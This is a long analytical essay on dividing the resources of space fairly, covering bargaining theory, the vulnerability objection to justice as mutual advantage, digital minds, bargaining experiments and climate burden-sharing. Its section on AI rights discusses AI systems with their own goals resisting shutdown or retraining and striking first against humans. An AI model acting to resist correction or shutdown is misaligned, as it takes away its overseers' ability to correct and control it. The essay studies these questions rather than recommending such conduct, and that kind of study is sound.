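A register of people would show who had a claim to the resources of space, but people would receive their share only if stronger parties honoured those claims. In bargaining theory, a weak party's share depends largely on whether the others need its consent. If they do, it gets part of the surplus even when it brings nothing to the deal, but it may get nothing if the others can make the deal without it.

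Suppose A could secure 60 units alone, B 10, and C none. A and B can secure all 100 units together, and C's help adds nothing. If all three must agree, the Nash solution divides the surplus of 30 equally, so A, B and C get 70, 20 and 10. If A and B can act without C, the Shapley value, which gives each party the value it adds on average, results in shares of 75, 25 and 0.

C is equally weak in both cases, so its 10 units come entirely from its veto. A and B would each gain 5 units without that veto, so they have a reason to look for a way around it. Caution would reduce C's share here too, from 10 units to 6 if its utility were the square root of its share.

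People who own nothing, and whose work machines can do, still have something like a veto wherever they can vote out a government or make a country hard to run. Future generations have no say in a treaty that countries sign today, but they can usually abandon it later. AI systems that enforced the treaty forever would remove that power.

Animals cannot agree to a bargain or resist how they are treated. Forethought points out that people who faced discrimination and cruelty made progress partly by protesting and striking, which chickens cannot do. Some digital minds might have this kind of power and others might not, since one AI system might be able to refuse to work while developers design another never to complain. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that companies might routinely delete huge numbers of digital minds to make room for newer versions.

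### Gentle usage without justice

Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist or retaliate. He thought people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" as a matter of humanity, but not of justice. The creatures could own nothing securely, because they would have to give up whatever people wanted.

Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves just as superior to Native Americans and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" in dealing with them. In many countries, he wrote, men had reduced women to similar slavery, although women were usually able to break the men's alliance.

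In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Sugden (2019) defends Hume by pointing out that he used the word "justice" narrowly, for rules about property, exchange and promises. A father's duty to care for his child falls outside those rules, but Hume probably thought it just as strict as the duty to repay a debt. British parishes at the time had a legal duty to support the destitute and taxed local property to pay for it.

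This is a good defence of Hume, but parish relief kept people alive without giving them a share of the land. If A and B owe C only gentle usage, they can give C a comfortable life and keep every galaxy for themselves. That might satisfy C, but C would lose everything if A and B stopped caring.

Gauthier accepted a similar conclusion about his own theory. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

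### The vulnerability objection

Many philosophers think justice as mutual advantage is refuted by its conclusion that people with no bargaining power are owed nothing. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) explains that many people think justice requires, if it requires anything, that nobody starve because they are ill or disabled. A theory with this implication may describe an arrangement that benefits everyone else, but it doesn't seem much like a theory of justice.

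Barry thought that Hume had nevertheless explained a lot of history. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), a section of *Theories of Justice*, he wrote that Hume's account fits the enslavement of defeated peoples, the near-extermination of native peoples in North America and Australia, and the treatment of animals. People often ignored moral limits when their victims couldn't hit back, but Barry denied that this made their behaviour just.

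The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1990 that people's basic rights should depend on what they are like, not on how useful they are to others. He also noted that the way a society organises work affects who can contribute. Someone who can't read might be a valuable farm worker but unable to do an office job. Similarly, if AI companies build an economy that has no use for human labour, it seems unfair for those companies to give people nothing because they aren't useful.

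In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objected that social contract theories confuse the people who choose the rules with the people the rules are for. A baby can't negotiate, but the negotiators can still make rules for its benefit. The philosopher Eggers, defending contract theories, makes the related point that the agreement is only hypothetical, so being unable to sign it doesn't exclude anybody. C's problem is instead that selfish parties gain nothing by including it.

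### Sympathy, later cooperation and insurance

A defender of mutual advantage can include C by dropping the assumption that the parties are selfish. If A cares about C, then C's welfare is part of A's utility, and A will bargain for it. Andrew Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that a contract theory can require decent treatment for many animals, though it may give some beings a higher standing than others.

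Sympathy is uneven, which weakens this reply. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* notes that people's sympathy for animals goes mainly to pets and animals like them, and that most animal suffering is a by-product of making money or doing research. Someone can therefore cause a great deal of suffering without being a sadist. Digital minds might have the same problem. A charming chatbot could attract more sympathy than a mind that suffered while sorting invoices.

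A defender can also say that weak parties may be useful later. Children grow up, and most sick people recover. The same argument gives people a selfish reason to treat today's AI systems well if those systems might one day be powerful and remember how people treated them. But it gives no such reason to treat a cow well, or an AI system that its developers plan to delete next month.

Insurance is a more promising reply, because almost everyone is helpless at some point in life. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argued that critics wrongly assume that only contributors may receive benefits. His later book, *Strategic Justice*, has a model in which people meet repeatedly in pairs and take turns being strong. Eriksson describes how it works.

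In each meeting, one person produces something and decides how much to share. The other person can sometimes destroy the product if the offer is too low, and at other times can do nothing. People share half in both cases, because if someone cheats an innocent partner, others make them no offers from then on and refuse the offers they make. Everyone does better under this rule than if producers shared only with people who could retaliate, since everyone is sometimes helpless.

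Eriksson objects that the reason for sharing disappears once people can identify those who will always be helpless. Healthy people could then insure each other and leave out the permanently disabled. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the objection that mutual advantage can never protect vulnerable people from the objection that it can't guarantee their protection. A model like Vanderschraaf's is enough to answer the first, but the second still stands.

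Insurance can also provide very little to the helpless. Suppose two people will share some resources, one of them will turn out to be helpless, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. Before learning which one, someone with an even chance of being helpless would choose an equal split. Someone with a 10% chance would reserve only 1.2% of the resources for the helpless person, and someone with a 1% chance would reserve about 0.01%.

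### Vetoes, trustees and guaranteed minimums

Barry argued that if the parties pursue only their own ends, the only way to guarantee protection for animals is to require their assent to the agreement too. He suggested imagining a negotiation on Noah's Ark among representatives of all sentient beings who don't know which species they belong to. In a real negotiation, a trustee would have to accept or refuse terms on the animals' behalf.

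Trustees may neglect people who can't supervise them. The American government has held land and money in trust for individual Native Americans since 1887, and in 2009 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over how badly it had managed those assets. Those beneficiaries could sue, but animals and future people would need someone else to sue for them.

The powerful can also abolish a trustee. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, then let the post lapse when the first term ended in 2006. Wales has had a similar commissioner since 2016, but the commissioner can only advise and review, so public bodies can ignore the advice. A trustee with a veto would be harder to ignore but also worth bribing. In eighteenth-century Poland, any member of parliament could block its business, and foreign powers paid members to do so.

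A guaranteed minimum doesn't require anyone to negotiate for C. Suppose A and B must set aside 5 of the 100 units for C before they divide the rest. Their surplus falls from 30 to 25, so the shares of A, B and C become 72.5, 22.5 and 5. A and B both still gain from the deal, but each gives up 2.5 units even though A would otherwise get three times as much as B. B might reasonably ask A to contribute more.

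Guaranteeing a minimum to those without power could take as few resources as satisfying people with modest wants. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 0.01% of all resources to humans and 99.99% to digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than humans can. They think this might still be more than 90% as good as the best possible outcome from an ordinary human point of view. By Ord's figures, the human share would be two million galaxies.

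Such a deal is hard to keep after one side has become much stronger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They then ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to agree, given that many people would object to genetically engineering children to be obedient. A veto also wouldn't protect C if A could design C to always say yes.

Copying is a problem for minimums as well as for equal shares. Shulman and Bostrom warn that an equal income for everyone might fall to the level a digital mind needs, which could be too little to keep a human alive.

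### Stronger parties who care

The powerless could also benefit from allies who have something to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought suggest that even if most people care little about digital minds, the minority who do care could trade with the others to have digital minds treated better. Suppose A gains 2 units by mistreating digital minds, and B would sacrifice up to 5 units to stop it. If B gives A 3.5 units to stop, each is 1.5 units better off, and the digital minds are treated better despite having no bargaining power.

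But A might then create more digital minds just to be paid for not mistreating them. In the 1990s, some Christian groups bought the freedom of thousands of enslaved people in Sudan, and UNICEF objected that the payments could encourage more slave-taking. B's money protects the digital minds only if A can't profit by creating more of them to threaten.

For the powerless to be treated well, someone with power must care about them, which is why Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power as a major obstacle. If one person in a hundred cared enough to pay for good treatment, a ruling group of ten people picked at random would have only about a 10% chance of including such a person. A group of a thousand would almost certainly include one. But rulers aren't picked at random, and the qualities that help people gain power may make them less likely to care.

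People who each care only a little about a shared good could achieve more of it by acting together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it either with copies of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so each would choose copies if acting alone. If they all choose the shared good instead, each person loses one galaxy of copies but gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which they value 1,000 times as much as what they lost.

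Good treatment of animals could be a shared good of this kind. In a larger example, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each values a dollar spent on personal projects five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Acting separately, they spend nothing on the shared good, but if they can coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on it. Fewer than five billion people, or one ruler who owned everything, would spend nothing on it.

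Coordination is difficult because everyone would prefer the others to pay. Forethought thinks that taxation is the most reliable solution, since voluntary contracts leave people free to hold out, and future technology might let them stop caring about the cause to avoid paying. The model also assumes that people spend more on a cause when their money achieves more, which isn't true of people who always give a fixed fraction of their income. The powerless benefit only if most people value helping them.

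### Rights that give AI systems an alternative to conflict

Current law treats an AI system as powerless even if it can resist humans. The company that owns it can shut it down or retrain it at any time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes conflict more likely. An AI system with goals of its own would have reason to resist, humans would have reason to stop it before it could, and each side would do best by striking first.

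They don't think a right not to be shut down would solve this, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. Threatening punishment wouldn't help much either, since the AI system already expects to be shut down. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. An AI system might then trade a cancer cure for computing power. One such trade wouldn't prevent a war, but a long series of them could make peace worth more than victory.

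These payoffs illustrate the argument:

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep the peace | 50 each | 80 each |
| One side attacks | Attacker 70, victim 0 | Attacker 70, victim 0 |
| Both sides attack | 20 each | 20 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. With trade, attacking a peaceful partner means giving up a payoff of 80 to get 70. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so keeping the peace is the better choice only for a side that is more than two-thirds sure the other will do the same. Rights can therefore make peace possible, but they don't guarantee it.

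The same rights would change the disagreement point in ordinary bargaining. Suppose an AI system and a company can produce 100 units together, and the company could get 50 by replacing the system. If the system gets nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives the company 75 and the system 25. If the system could keep its property and earn 30 elsewhere, the company would get 60 and the system 40. The company therefore has a reason to oppose these rights, even if they make everyone safer.

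AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called demands for AI rights "a huge mistake" because people might lose the right to shut AI systems down (quoted in *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*). His objection applies most directly to a right not to be shut down, and Salib and Goldstein don't rely on that right. Still, an AI system that owned its own computers and could sue anyone who damaged them would be harder to switch off.

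These rights would also do little for a digital mind that had nothing to sell or did not want to use them. Humans could end up in that position too. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could go on trading with AI systems that were better at everything, as long as the systems' time was worth more in other jobs. This follows from standard economics, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition from cheap digital minds could push wages below what humans need to survive.

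### Evidence on whether altruism is enough

One test of a country's altruism is how much it spends on people who cannot vote there. In 2024 the main donor governments gave about 0.33% of national income in foreign aid, while rich countries spent about 21% of national output on social programmes, mostly at home. Governments also give aid to gain influence, so the 0.33% overstates their altruism. But 0.33% of the reachable galaxies would be 66 million galaxies, far more than the powerless would need to live well.

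Great wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. A similar fraction of the resources of space would be enough for a very generous minimum, but that minimum wouldn't protect anyone from what owners did with the other 94%.

People have sometimes paid a lot to stop others from doing harm. In 1833 the British Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, as part of abolishing slavery in most of the empire. The roughly 800,000 people freed got none of the money. They did have some power, since a large revolt in Jamaica had alarmed Parliament the year before.

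Votes about farm animals are a cleaner test, because animals can't revolt. In 2016, 78% of voters in Massachusetts supported a ban on selling eggs from hens in small cages, although most eggs Americans bought came from caged hens. This fits Forethought's argument that people will support a shared sacrifice they wouldn't make alone. But in 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, which would have cost them more than the egg ban cost voters in Massachusetts.

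Meat grown from cells would provide a better test if it tasted the same as farmed meat and cost no more, because people could then spare animals while giving up almost nothing. If most people switched and then voted to ban factory farms, a small amount of altruism might be enough to protect digital minds when doing so requires little sacrifice. If they kept eating farmed animals out of habit, people who want to protect the powerless should put more effort into securing vetoes and legal minimums while those who would have to grant them still need others' consent.

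## How people divide when power, effort and equality conflict

Aid budgets and votes about farm animals show how people treat those who can't bargain. To learn how people treat each other when both sides can refuse a deal, researchers can run laboratory experiments in which one person has a better fallback and another has earned a larger claim, then see which of the two the agreed split reflects more closely.

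### Leaving the talks and waiting them out

A fallback can be something a party gets by leaving the talks for good, such as a worker's job offer from another firm. Economists call this an outside option. A fallback can also be a payoff during delay, which a party receives for as long as the talks continue, such as the money a worker earns from odd jobs during a strike.

If A and B can get their fallbacks of 60 and 10 only by leaving for good, the split is 60/40, as in the earlier example. Suppose instead that they are equally patient, are negotiating over an income of 100 units a year, and receive 60 and 10 units a year during the talks. At 60/40, A would lose nothing from another year of talks and B would lose 30 units, so A can wait for a better offer. At 75/25, each would lose 15 units by waiting a year.

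With B's fallback at 10, A's share depends on which kind of fallback it has:

| A's fallback | A's share if it must leave to get it | A's share if it gets it during the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 55 |
| 40 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 75 |
| 80 | 80 | 85 |

The last column matches the Nash solution. An outside option adds nothing until it exceeds 50, and each unit above 50 adds one unit. A country that mines asteroids while diplomats argue has a payoff during delay. A country that could settle its own region of space only by abandoning the talks should gain nothing from that option if the region is worth less than half of the total.

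Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, criticised economists for treating outside options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash formula. The results of their bargaining experiment favoured the alternative prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless someone would take it.

A later experiment was less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied patience, outside options, the risk of a breakdown and who moved first. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and people with one seemed to expect this. Many pairs wasted money, but stronger players still tended to do better. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, estimated that players in that experiment responded to bargaining power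 48 to 88% as much as the theory predicted, depending on the measure.

Outside options also seem to matter when nobody enforces the deal. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, modelled honest people who find it hard to resist the temptation to cheat. They compared splitting the surplus equally with "deal-me-out", under which the parties split the total equally unless one of them would do better by leaving. A version of deal-me-out that allowed for temptation predicted behaviour best. Rival powers with no court to enforce their agreements may be in a similar position, provided they are honest to some degree.

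### How much a better fallback is worth

Anbarci and Feltovich ran an experiment with 176 people, mostly students, at the University of Aberdeen. Pairs divided £10. Beforehand, each person spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers for 15 pence per string, and their total earnings became their disagreement payoff. One person in each pair usually had shorter strings, but nobody told the participants this.

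Half of the participants each made a single demand without seeing the other's, and if the two demands came to more than £10, both got only their disagreement payoffs. The other half had about two minutes to exchange offers. Under the Nash solution, every extra £1 between the two fallbacks should move 50 pence from the weaker person to the stronger one. The table shows how much of this predicted effect appeared in the agreements:

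| | Neither fallback above £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single demands | 25% | 72% |
| Exchanging offers | 68% | 87% |

Chance could explain the difference between 87% and 100%. If these responses held for gaps of any size, A would get about 60 of 100 units from a disagreement point of (40, 10), instead of the Nash solution's 65. From (60, 10), A would get about 72 instead of 75.

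The most likely reason for the change is that an equal split would leave the stronger person with less than their fallback. Among pairs who exchanged offers, 42% of agreements were equal splits when neither person had a fallback above £5, the value of an equal share, but only 8% were when one did. A norm of equality therefore seems to restrain people who are somewhat stronger than their partners much more than it restrains people whose fallback is worth more than half. This suggests that equal shares of space would be less likely if one party entered the talks with a fallback of 60.

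One exception is a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, in which the favoured person could get about four fifths of the money without a deal, yet many pairs split it equally. They bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, so the favoured person may have been too embarrassed to demand more. National leaders also meet face to face, but they would have to explain such generosity to people at home.

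Exact equality also has a special appeal. In an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues, proposers could demand either 85% of the money or one other share. They gave up the 85% more often when the other share was 50% than when it was 45% or 55%, even though 55% would have left them with more money than 50%.

### Advantages that people have earned

In *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985), Hoffman and Spitzer tested whether people use an advantage more freely when they have earned it. Some participants got the stronger position by chance and others by winning a game of skill. The experimenters also varied whether the instructions presented use of the advantage as acceptable.

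Anbarci and Feltovich report that winning the game made only a small difference by itself. People exploited their position when they had won it and the instructions approved of using it, and the approval mattered more. Even then, the stronger person got less on average than they could have had by refusing to deal. Gächter and Riedl (2003) give more weight to the game. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, they describe winners as more selfish than people who got the position by chance.

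What counts as earning an advantage is also debatable. In a study by Karl Schurter and Bart Wilson, people who could divide money however they liked gave away less if they were chosen for that role by a quiz than if they were chosen by a die roll. Those chosen for the number of university credits they had taken gave away the least.

In these experiments, the person with the better claim also had more power. Gächter and Riedl separated the two. They paired up 90 students in Vienna and asked them to imagine they were heads of department in a firm. In each pair, whoever did better in a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to a salary of 1,660 points, and the other a claim to 830. The firm's budget then usually fell from 2,490 points to 2,050, worth about €15, so it could no longer meet both claims. The pair had 15 minutes to agree on a new division, and both got nothing if they failed.

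Since the two had the same disagreement payoff, the Nash solution divides the money equally, and in earlier experiments without claims nearly everyone split it equally. Here the quiz winner got 60.5% on average. The most common agreement gave the winner two thirds, in proportion to the old claims, and only 11% of agreements were equal splits. The losers largely accepted this. Before the bargaining, they estimated on average that a neutral arbitrator would consider 61.6% a fair share for the winner, while the winners estimated 64%.

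This is good evidence that people will honour a claim that has no power behind it. It is weaker evidence that they reward contribution, because the quiz winners hadn't produced any of the money. On average they had answered about three more of the 16 questions correctly than the losers, and the firm's policy gave them twice the salary for that. An AI company could cite this result only if someone, such as a government, had promised it a share of space. Equality was also harder than usual to ask for, because an equal split would have given the loser 1,025 points, well above the original claim of 830. Paying the loser's claim in full would have left the winner with 59.5%, close to the winners' actual average share.

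Conflicting ideas of fairness also caused delay. When the shares each person thought fair added up to more than the whole, pairs took about 12 minutes to agree, compared with 7 for the others. Seven of the 44 pairs who bargained for real money ended up with nothing, although their failure was only indirectly linked to their ideas of fairness.

Gächter and Riedl then asked another 22 pairs the question about the arbitrator before the quiz, when nobody knew who would win. The average agreement was about the same, but people's answers no longer predicted how they bargained. The sample is small, but it suggests that if rivals settle on fair principles before they know who will be strong, those principles may have little effect on how they bargain afterwards unless they have also signed something binding.

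### Which kind of equality

People who want an equal division may still disagree about what to equalise. In the earlier experiment with $20 and $5 prizes, some pairs equalised the lottery tickets and others the expected winnings. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) tested when each kind of equality matters by varying who knew about the prizes.

Equal winnings were common only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Otherwise, agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets, even if the $20 player knew both prizes. The $20 player rarely volunteered to make up for the difference, so the $5 player had to know about it to ask for equal winnings.

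Asking also risked disagreement, which was most common, at 33%, when the $5 player knew both prizes but didn't know whether the $20 player did. A $20 player who heard that the other prize was only $5 might honestly doubt it, and the $5 player couldn't tell honest doubt from a bluff. When players weren't told what their partners knew, the extra disagreements cancelled out the better terms, so $5 players who knew both prizes earned no more on average than those who didn't.

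Roth describes a related experiment that gave bargainers strategically equivalent information about the prizes, but expressed them in an artificial commodity instead of money. This information didn't affect the agreements in the same way. A bargainer seems to need an argument that the other side recognises as fair, and equal money is easier to recognise as fair than equal amounts of an invented commodity. Similarly, equal numbers of galaxies would probably be easier to recognise as fair than equal satisfaction. A weak country might also have to find out how much a strong one expected to gain from space before it could ask for compensation.

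### From small stakes to permanent shares

Most of these participants were students in Europe or the United States. In 2001, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that average offers in ultimatum games ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake across 15 small-scale societies. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on working with others outside the family. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden later had Americans and Norwegians decide how to divide pay between two workers. Both groups accepted more inequality when it reflected performance than when it reflected luck, but Americans accepted more than Norwegians in each case. Rewarding performance may therefore have wide appeal, although people disagree about how large the reward should be.

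Researchers can survey people about AI directly, but respondents usually have nothing to lose. For example, 69% of Americans supported making large AI companies hand over half of their stock, which mostly belongs to other people. A more revealing question would be how much of that stock they would give to people in other countries.

Larger stakes can make people more willing to accept unequal offers. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in villages in north-east India with sums of up to 20,000 rupees, worth more than six months' pay. At the highest stakes, people almost never rejected even very unequal offers. Much of the generosity in small-stakes games comes from the proposer's fear of rejection, so a weak party that stood to gain a galaxy might get a poor offer and accept it.

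The participants also bargained for themselves, whereas diplomats would represent governments. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found in 1998 that groups of three offered less in the ultimatum game than individuals did, and were willing to accept less. If governments behave like these groups, they would be less generous than the laboratory results suggest.

Nobody in these experiments could become strong enough to overturn the agreed split. In Aberdeen, the stronger person in each pair had an average fallback of about £4.30 and the weaker one about £2.60, and the experimenters paid out whatever the two had agreed. A party that could secure 90% of space would have far more to lose from an equal split, and perhaps no one could make it keep its word. The laboratory evidence is most useful for predicting which arguments negotiators will find persuasive while their fallbacks are still similar. Once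 one side could take more than half on its own, the collapse of equal splits in Aberdeen is probably a better guide than their popularity elsewhere.

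## What climate burden-sharing shows

The laboratory bargains lasted minutes and involved small sums. Governments have argued for more than thirty years over how much carbon dioxide each country may still emit. Their dispute is the best-documented real one between parties who claim a larger share because they already use more and parties who want equal shares per person.

Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted since industrialisation, so any limit on temperature implies a limit on total emissions. In *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014) estimated that fossil fuels and industry could emit another 1,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2013 onwards for an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C. As with galaxies, any share that one country uses is unavailable to the others.

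### Rules for dividing the budget

Grandfathering, applied to the climate, gives each country future emissions in proportion to its present or past emissions. Equal per-capita shares give each country emissions in proportion to its population. Raupach and colleagues combine the two in one formula:

share = (1 − w) × share of world emissions + w × share of world population

where w runs from 0, pure grandfathering, to 1, equal shares per person. The table applies it to a high emitter with 25% of the world's emissions and 4% of its people, and to a low emitter with 7% of emissions and 18% of people:

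| w | High emitter's share | Low emitter's share | High emitter's allowance per person, as a multiple of the low emitter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 7% | 16 |
| ½ | 14.5% | 12.5% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 4% | 18% | 1 |

At 2012 emission rates, 1,400 billion tonnes would last the world about 40 years. The high emitter's share would last it 40 years at w = 0, 23 years at w = ½ and about six years at w = 1.

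Raupach and colleagues consider a blend the most workable choice. With equal shares, North America would have to cut its emissions by more than 15% a year, while Africa would have to cut its emissions by only 1.4%. Moving from w = 0 to w = ½ raises North America's required rate of cuts by about 30% and lowers Africa's by about 70%. This is a good argument for compromise, but it concerns what countries can manage rather than what they are owed, and it gives no reason to choose ½ over 0.4 or 0.7.

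The Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, proposed a plan called contraction and convergence, which blends the two rules over time. Countries start from their present emissions, the world total shrinks, and allowances move in a straight line towards equality per person by an agreed date. If world emissions fall steadily to zero over 60 years and allowances per person become equal after 30, the high emitter gets 12.75% of the whole budget, more than three times its share of the population, because its allowances are largest when there is most to share. A plan that ends in equality can therefore divide the whole budget in a way that is close to w = ½.

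Under historical responsibility, countries that emitted more in the past get smaller allowances. One version divides past and future emissions together, equally per person. By the end of 2012, countries had emitted 1,396 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and industry, and adding the remaining budget gives a total of 2,796 billion. The high emitter's 4% share would be 112 billion tonnes. If it had produced a quarter of past emissions, it would already have used 349 billion, so it would owe the rest of the world 237 billion tonnes before it burned anything more.

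### Arguments for equal shares

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi made the classic case for per-capita rights in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They were responding to a World Resources Institute report that listed India, China and Brazil among the countries most responsible for warming. The report had divided the credit for what oceans and forests absorb in proportion to each country's emissions, so the biggest polluters received the most credit. Agarwal and Narain divided it by population instead, which removed most of India's responsibility. They also objected to counting methane from a poor farmer's rice field the same way as exhaust from a rich family's second car.

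The philosopher Simon Caney favours global equality but rejects equal emission rights. In *Just Emissions*, Caney (2012) argues that people should have fair shares overall, which doesn't require equal shares of each good. Someone with fewer emission permits could have more of something else. People also have unequal needs, because some live in cold places, depend on medical equipment or lack access to clean energy. Even if everyone owns the world's common resources equally, the atmosphere is only one of them. Caney lists others, including seabed minerals, ocean fish and satellite orbits, and sees no reason to divide any one of them separately.

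This objection is strong for emissions but weaker for galaxies. Emission permits are a small part of what anyone owns, so other goods can make up for a shortage of them. The reachable galaxies are nearly all the resources there will ever be, so nothing on Earth could compensate someone who received none, at least if that person has linear values. Caney's argument still allows giving a larger share of space to people who are poor today.

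### Arguments for past use

Most philosophers who discuss grandfathering consider it a concession at best. Luc Bovens compares this view to how people see negotiating with the Mafia, where paying is better than bloodshed but nobody thinks the payment is fair. In *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), he tries to find a moral argument for grandfathering.

Bovens imagines a lake that hardly anyone used in 1800. Some families bought small boats, others bought large ones, and there was room for all of them. By 1960 the lake was getting crowded, so the authorities licensed the existing boats and required newcomers to buy a licence from an owner. Bovens thinks this is reasonable. Early factories seem similar, since at first their emissions harmed nobody and their owners invested in good faith. When fish stocks fall, the European Union also takes account of how much each country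 depends on fishing, rather than giving every citizen an equal catch.

But Bovens accepts that the comparison has limits. Someone who can't get a boat licence can take up another hobby, whereas a country without emission rights may stay poor. If Americans had emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians when emissions reached the atmosphere's limit, fixing that ratio forever would be "bordering on moral madness". He defends allowances that start unequal and steadily converge, along with payments from rich countries for what they emitted after that point.

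The political theorist Carl Knight doubts that early use creates any claim. In *What is grandfathering?* (2012), he points out that a right to take unowned things appeals to us because everyone has it, but people born later can't exercise it when nothing is left to take. He nevertheless defends a moderate version of grandfathering, in which past emissions are one reason among several for a larger allowance. He argues that people who have built their lives around cars and coal would suffer more on a small allowance.

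*Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight 2013) describes two equally rich countries that emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. Equal allowances would halve the first country's emissions and leave the second's unchanged. Knight suggests 6 and 4. If the harm to each country grows with the square of the fraction it has to cut, this division does the least total harm. A poor country would still get more than either, so Knight's argument matters mainly among rich countries. It would give Americans, who emitted 18 tonnes each in 2008, a somewhat larger allowance than Britons, who emitted 8.5.

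Any version of grandfathering gives countries that expect it a reason to emit more before the counting date. Caney objects mainly that pure grandfathering would deny poor countries the energy they need to escape poverty. He has also applied Cohen's argument about the kidnapper to rich countries that say a treaty needs their consent and that they will consent only to terms generous to themselves. The treaty may well need those terms, but only because the rich countries insist on them.

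One objection to historical responsibility is that few people in 1900 knew coal would warm the planet, and it seems harsh to charge people for what their great-grandparents did. This objection is weaker than it once was, because more than half of all fossil-fuel emissions have occurred since 1990, when governments already knew about the danger. People in rich countries also still benefit from much of the wealth that earlier emissions helped produce.

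### What governments agreed to

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 exempted poor countries from emissions limits and grandfathered rich ones, setting each rich country's limit as a percentage of its own past emissions, usually those of 1990. Most had to come down to 92%, while Australia could rise to 108% and Iceland to 110%. Russia's limit was 100% of its 1990 level, but its economy had since collapsed, so it received a large surplus of permits without making any effort to cut emissions.

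The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also requiring new commitments from poorer ones. Keeping the exemption for poorer countries therefore meant losing what was then the largest emitter.

The European Union began trading emission permits in 2005. Knight reports that governments had to give companies at least 95% of the permits free until 2007 and at least 90% from 2008 to 2012, mostly on the basis of past emissions. Many power companies then raised their prices as if they had paid for the permits and kept the extra revenue. Bovens's argument is about respecting investments, but these companies received more than they needed to protect theirs. Since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their permits. Industrial plants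 still receive some free permits, based on their past output and a standard set by the cleanest plants. The European Union is phasing out free permits for steel, cement and several other products by 2034.

At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, developing countries reacted angrily to a leaked Danish draft. Bovens recounts that, by their calculation, it would have left people in rich countries with about twice the emissions of people elsewhere in 2050. The conference ended without assigning emissions shares. Instead, rich countries promised to raise funding for poorer ones towards $100 billion a year by 2020, a target they reached two years late.

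Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years. Targets are meant to reflect countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities", and governments have agreed to explain why they consider their own targets fair. Nobody can reject a target for being too weak. These terms brought in nearly every country, but they don't ensure that the targets add up to any particular total. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C even if every country met its target.

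In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, unanimously advised that each country's climate target must represent its highest possible ambition, which depends on its past emissions, level of development and circumstances. A country that breaches its obligations may have to pay reparations. The opinion gives historical responsibility some legal weight, but it isn't binding and contains no formula, so two governments could still calculate very different shares for the same country.

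### Choosing the principle that costs least

The rule matters so much because permits are worth money. At $50 a tonne, each percentage point of a 1,400-billion-tonne budget is worth $700 billion. For the high emitter in the table, the difference between grandfathering and equal shares would be nearly $15 trillion.

Governments tend to prefer the principles that suit them. Brazil, which had industrialised late, proposed in 1997 that rich countries should cut emissions according to how much warming they had caused, while India has long favoured equal shares per person. In a 2010 study, Andreas Lange and colleagues tested for this pattern with a worldwide survey of people involved in climate policy. They found that the costs of each equity rule to a country or region could explain how much support respondents thought it had there. A government's support for a principle is poor evidence that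 the principle is fair, though its arguments may still be sincere and correct. An Indian negotiator can be right about equal shares even though India would gain from them.

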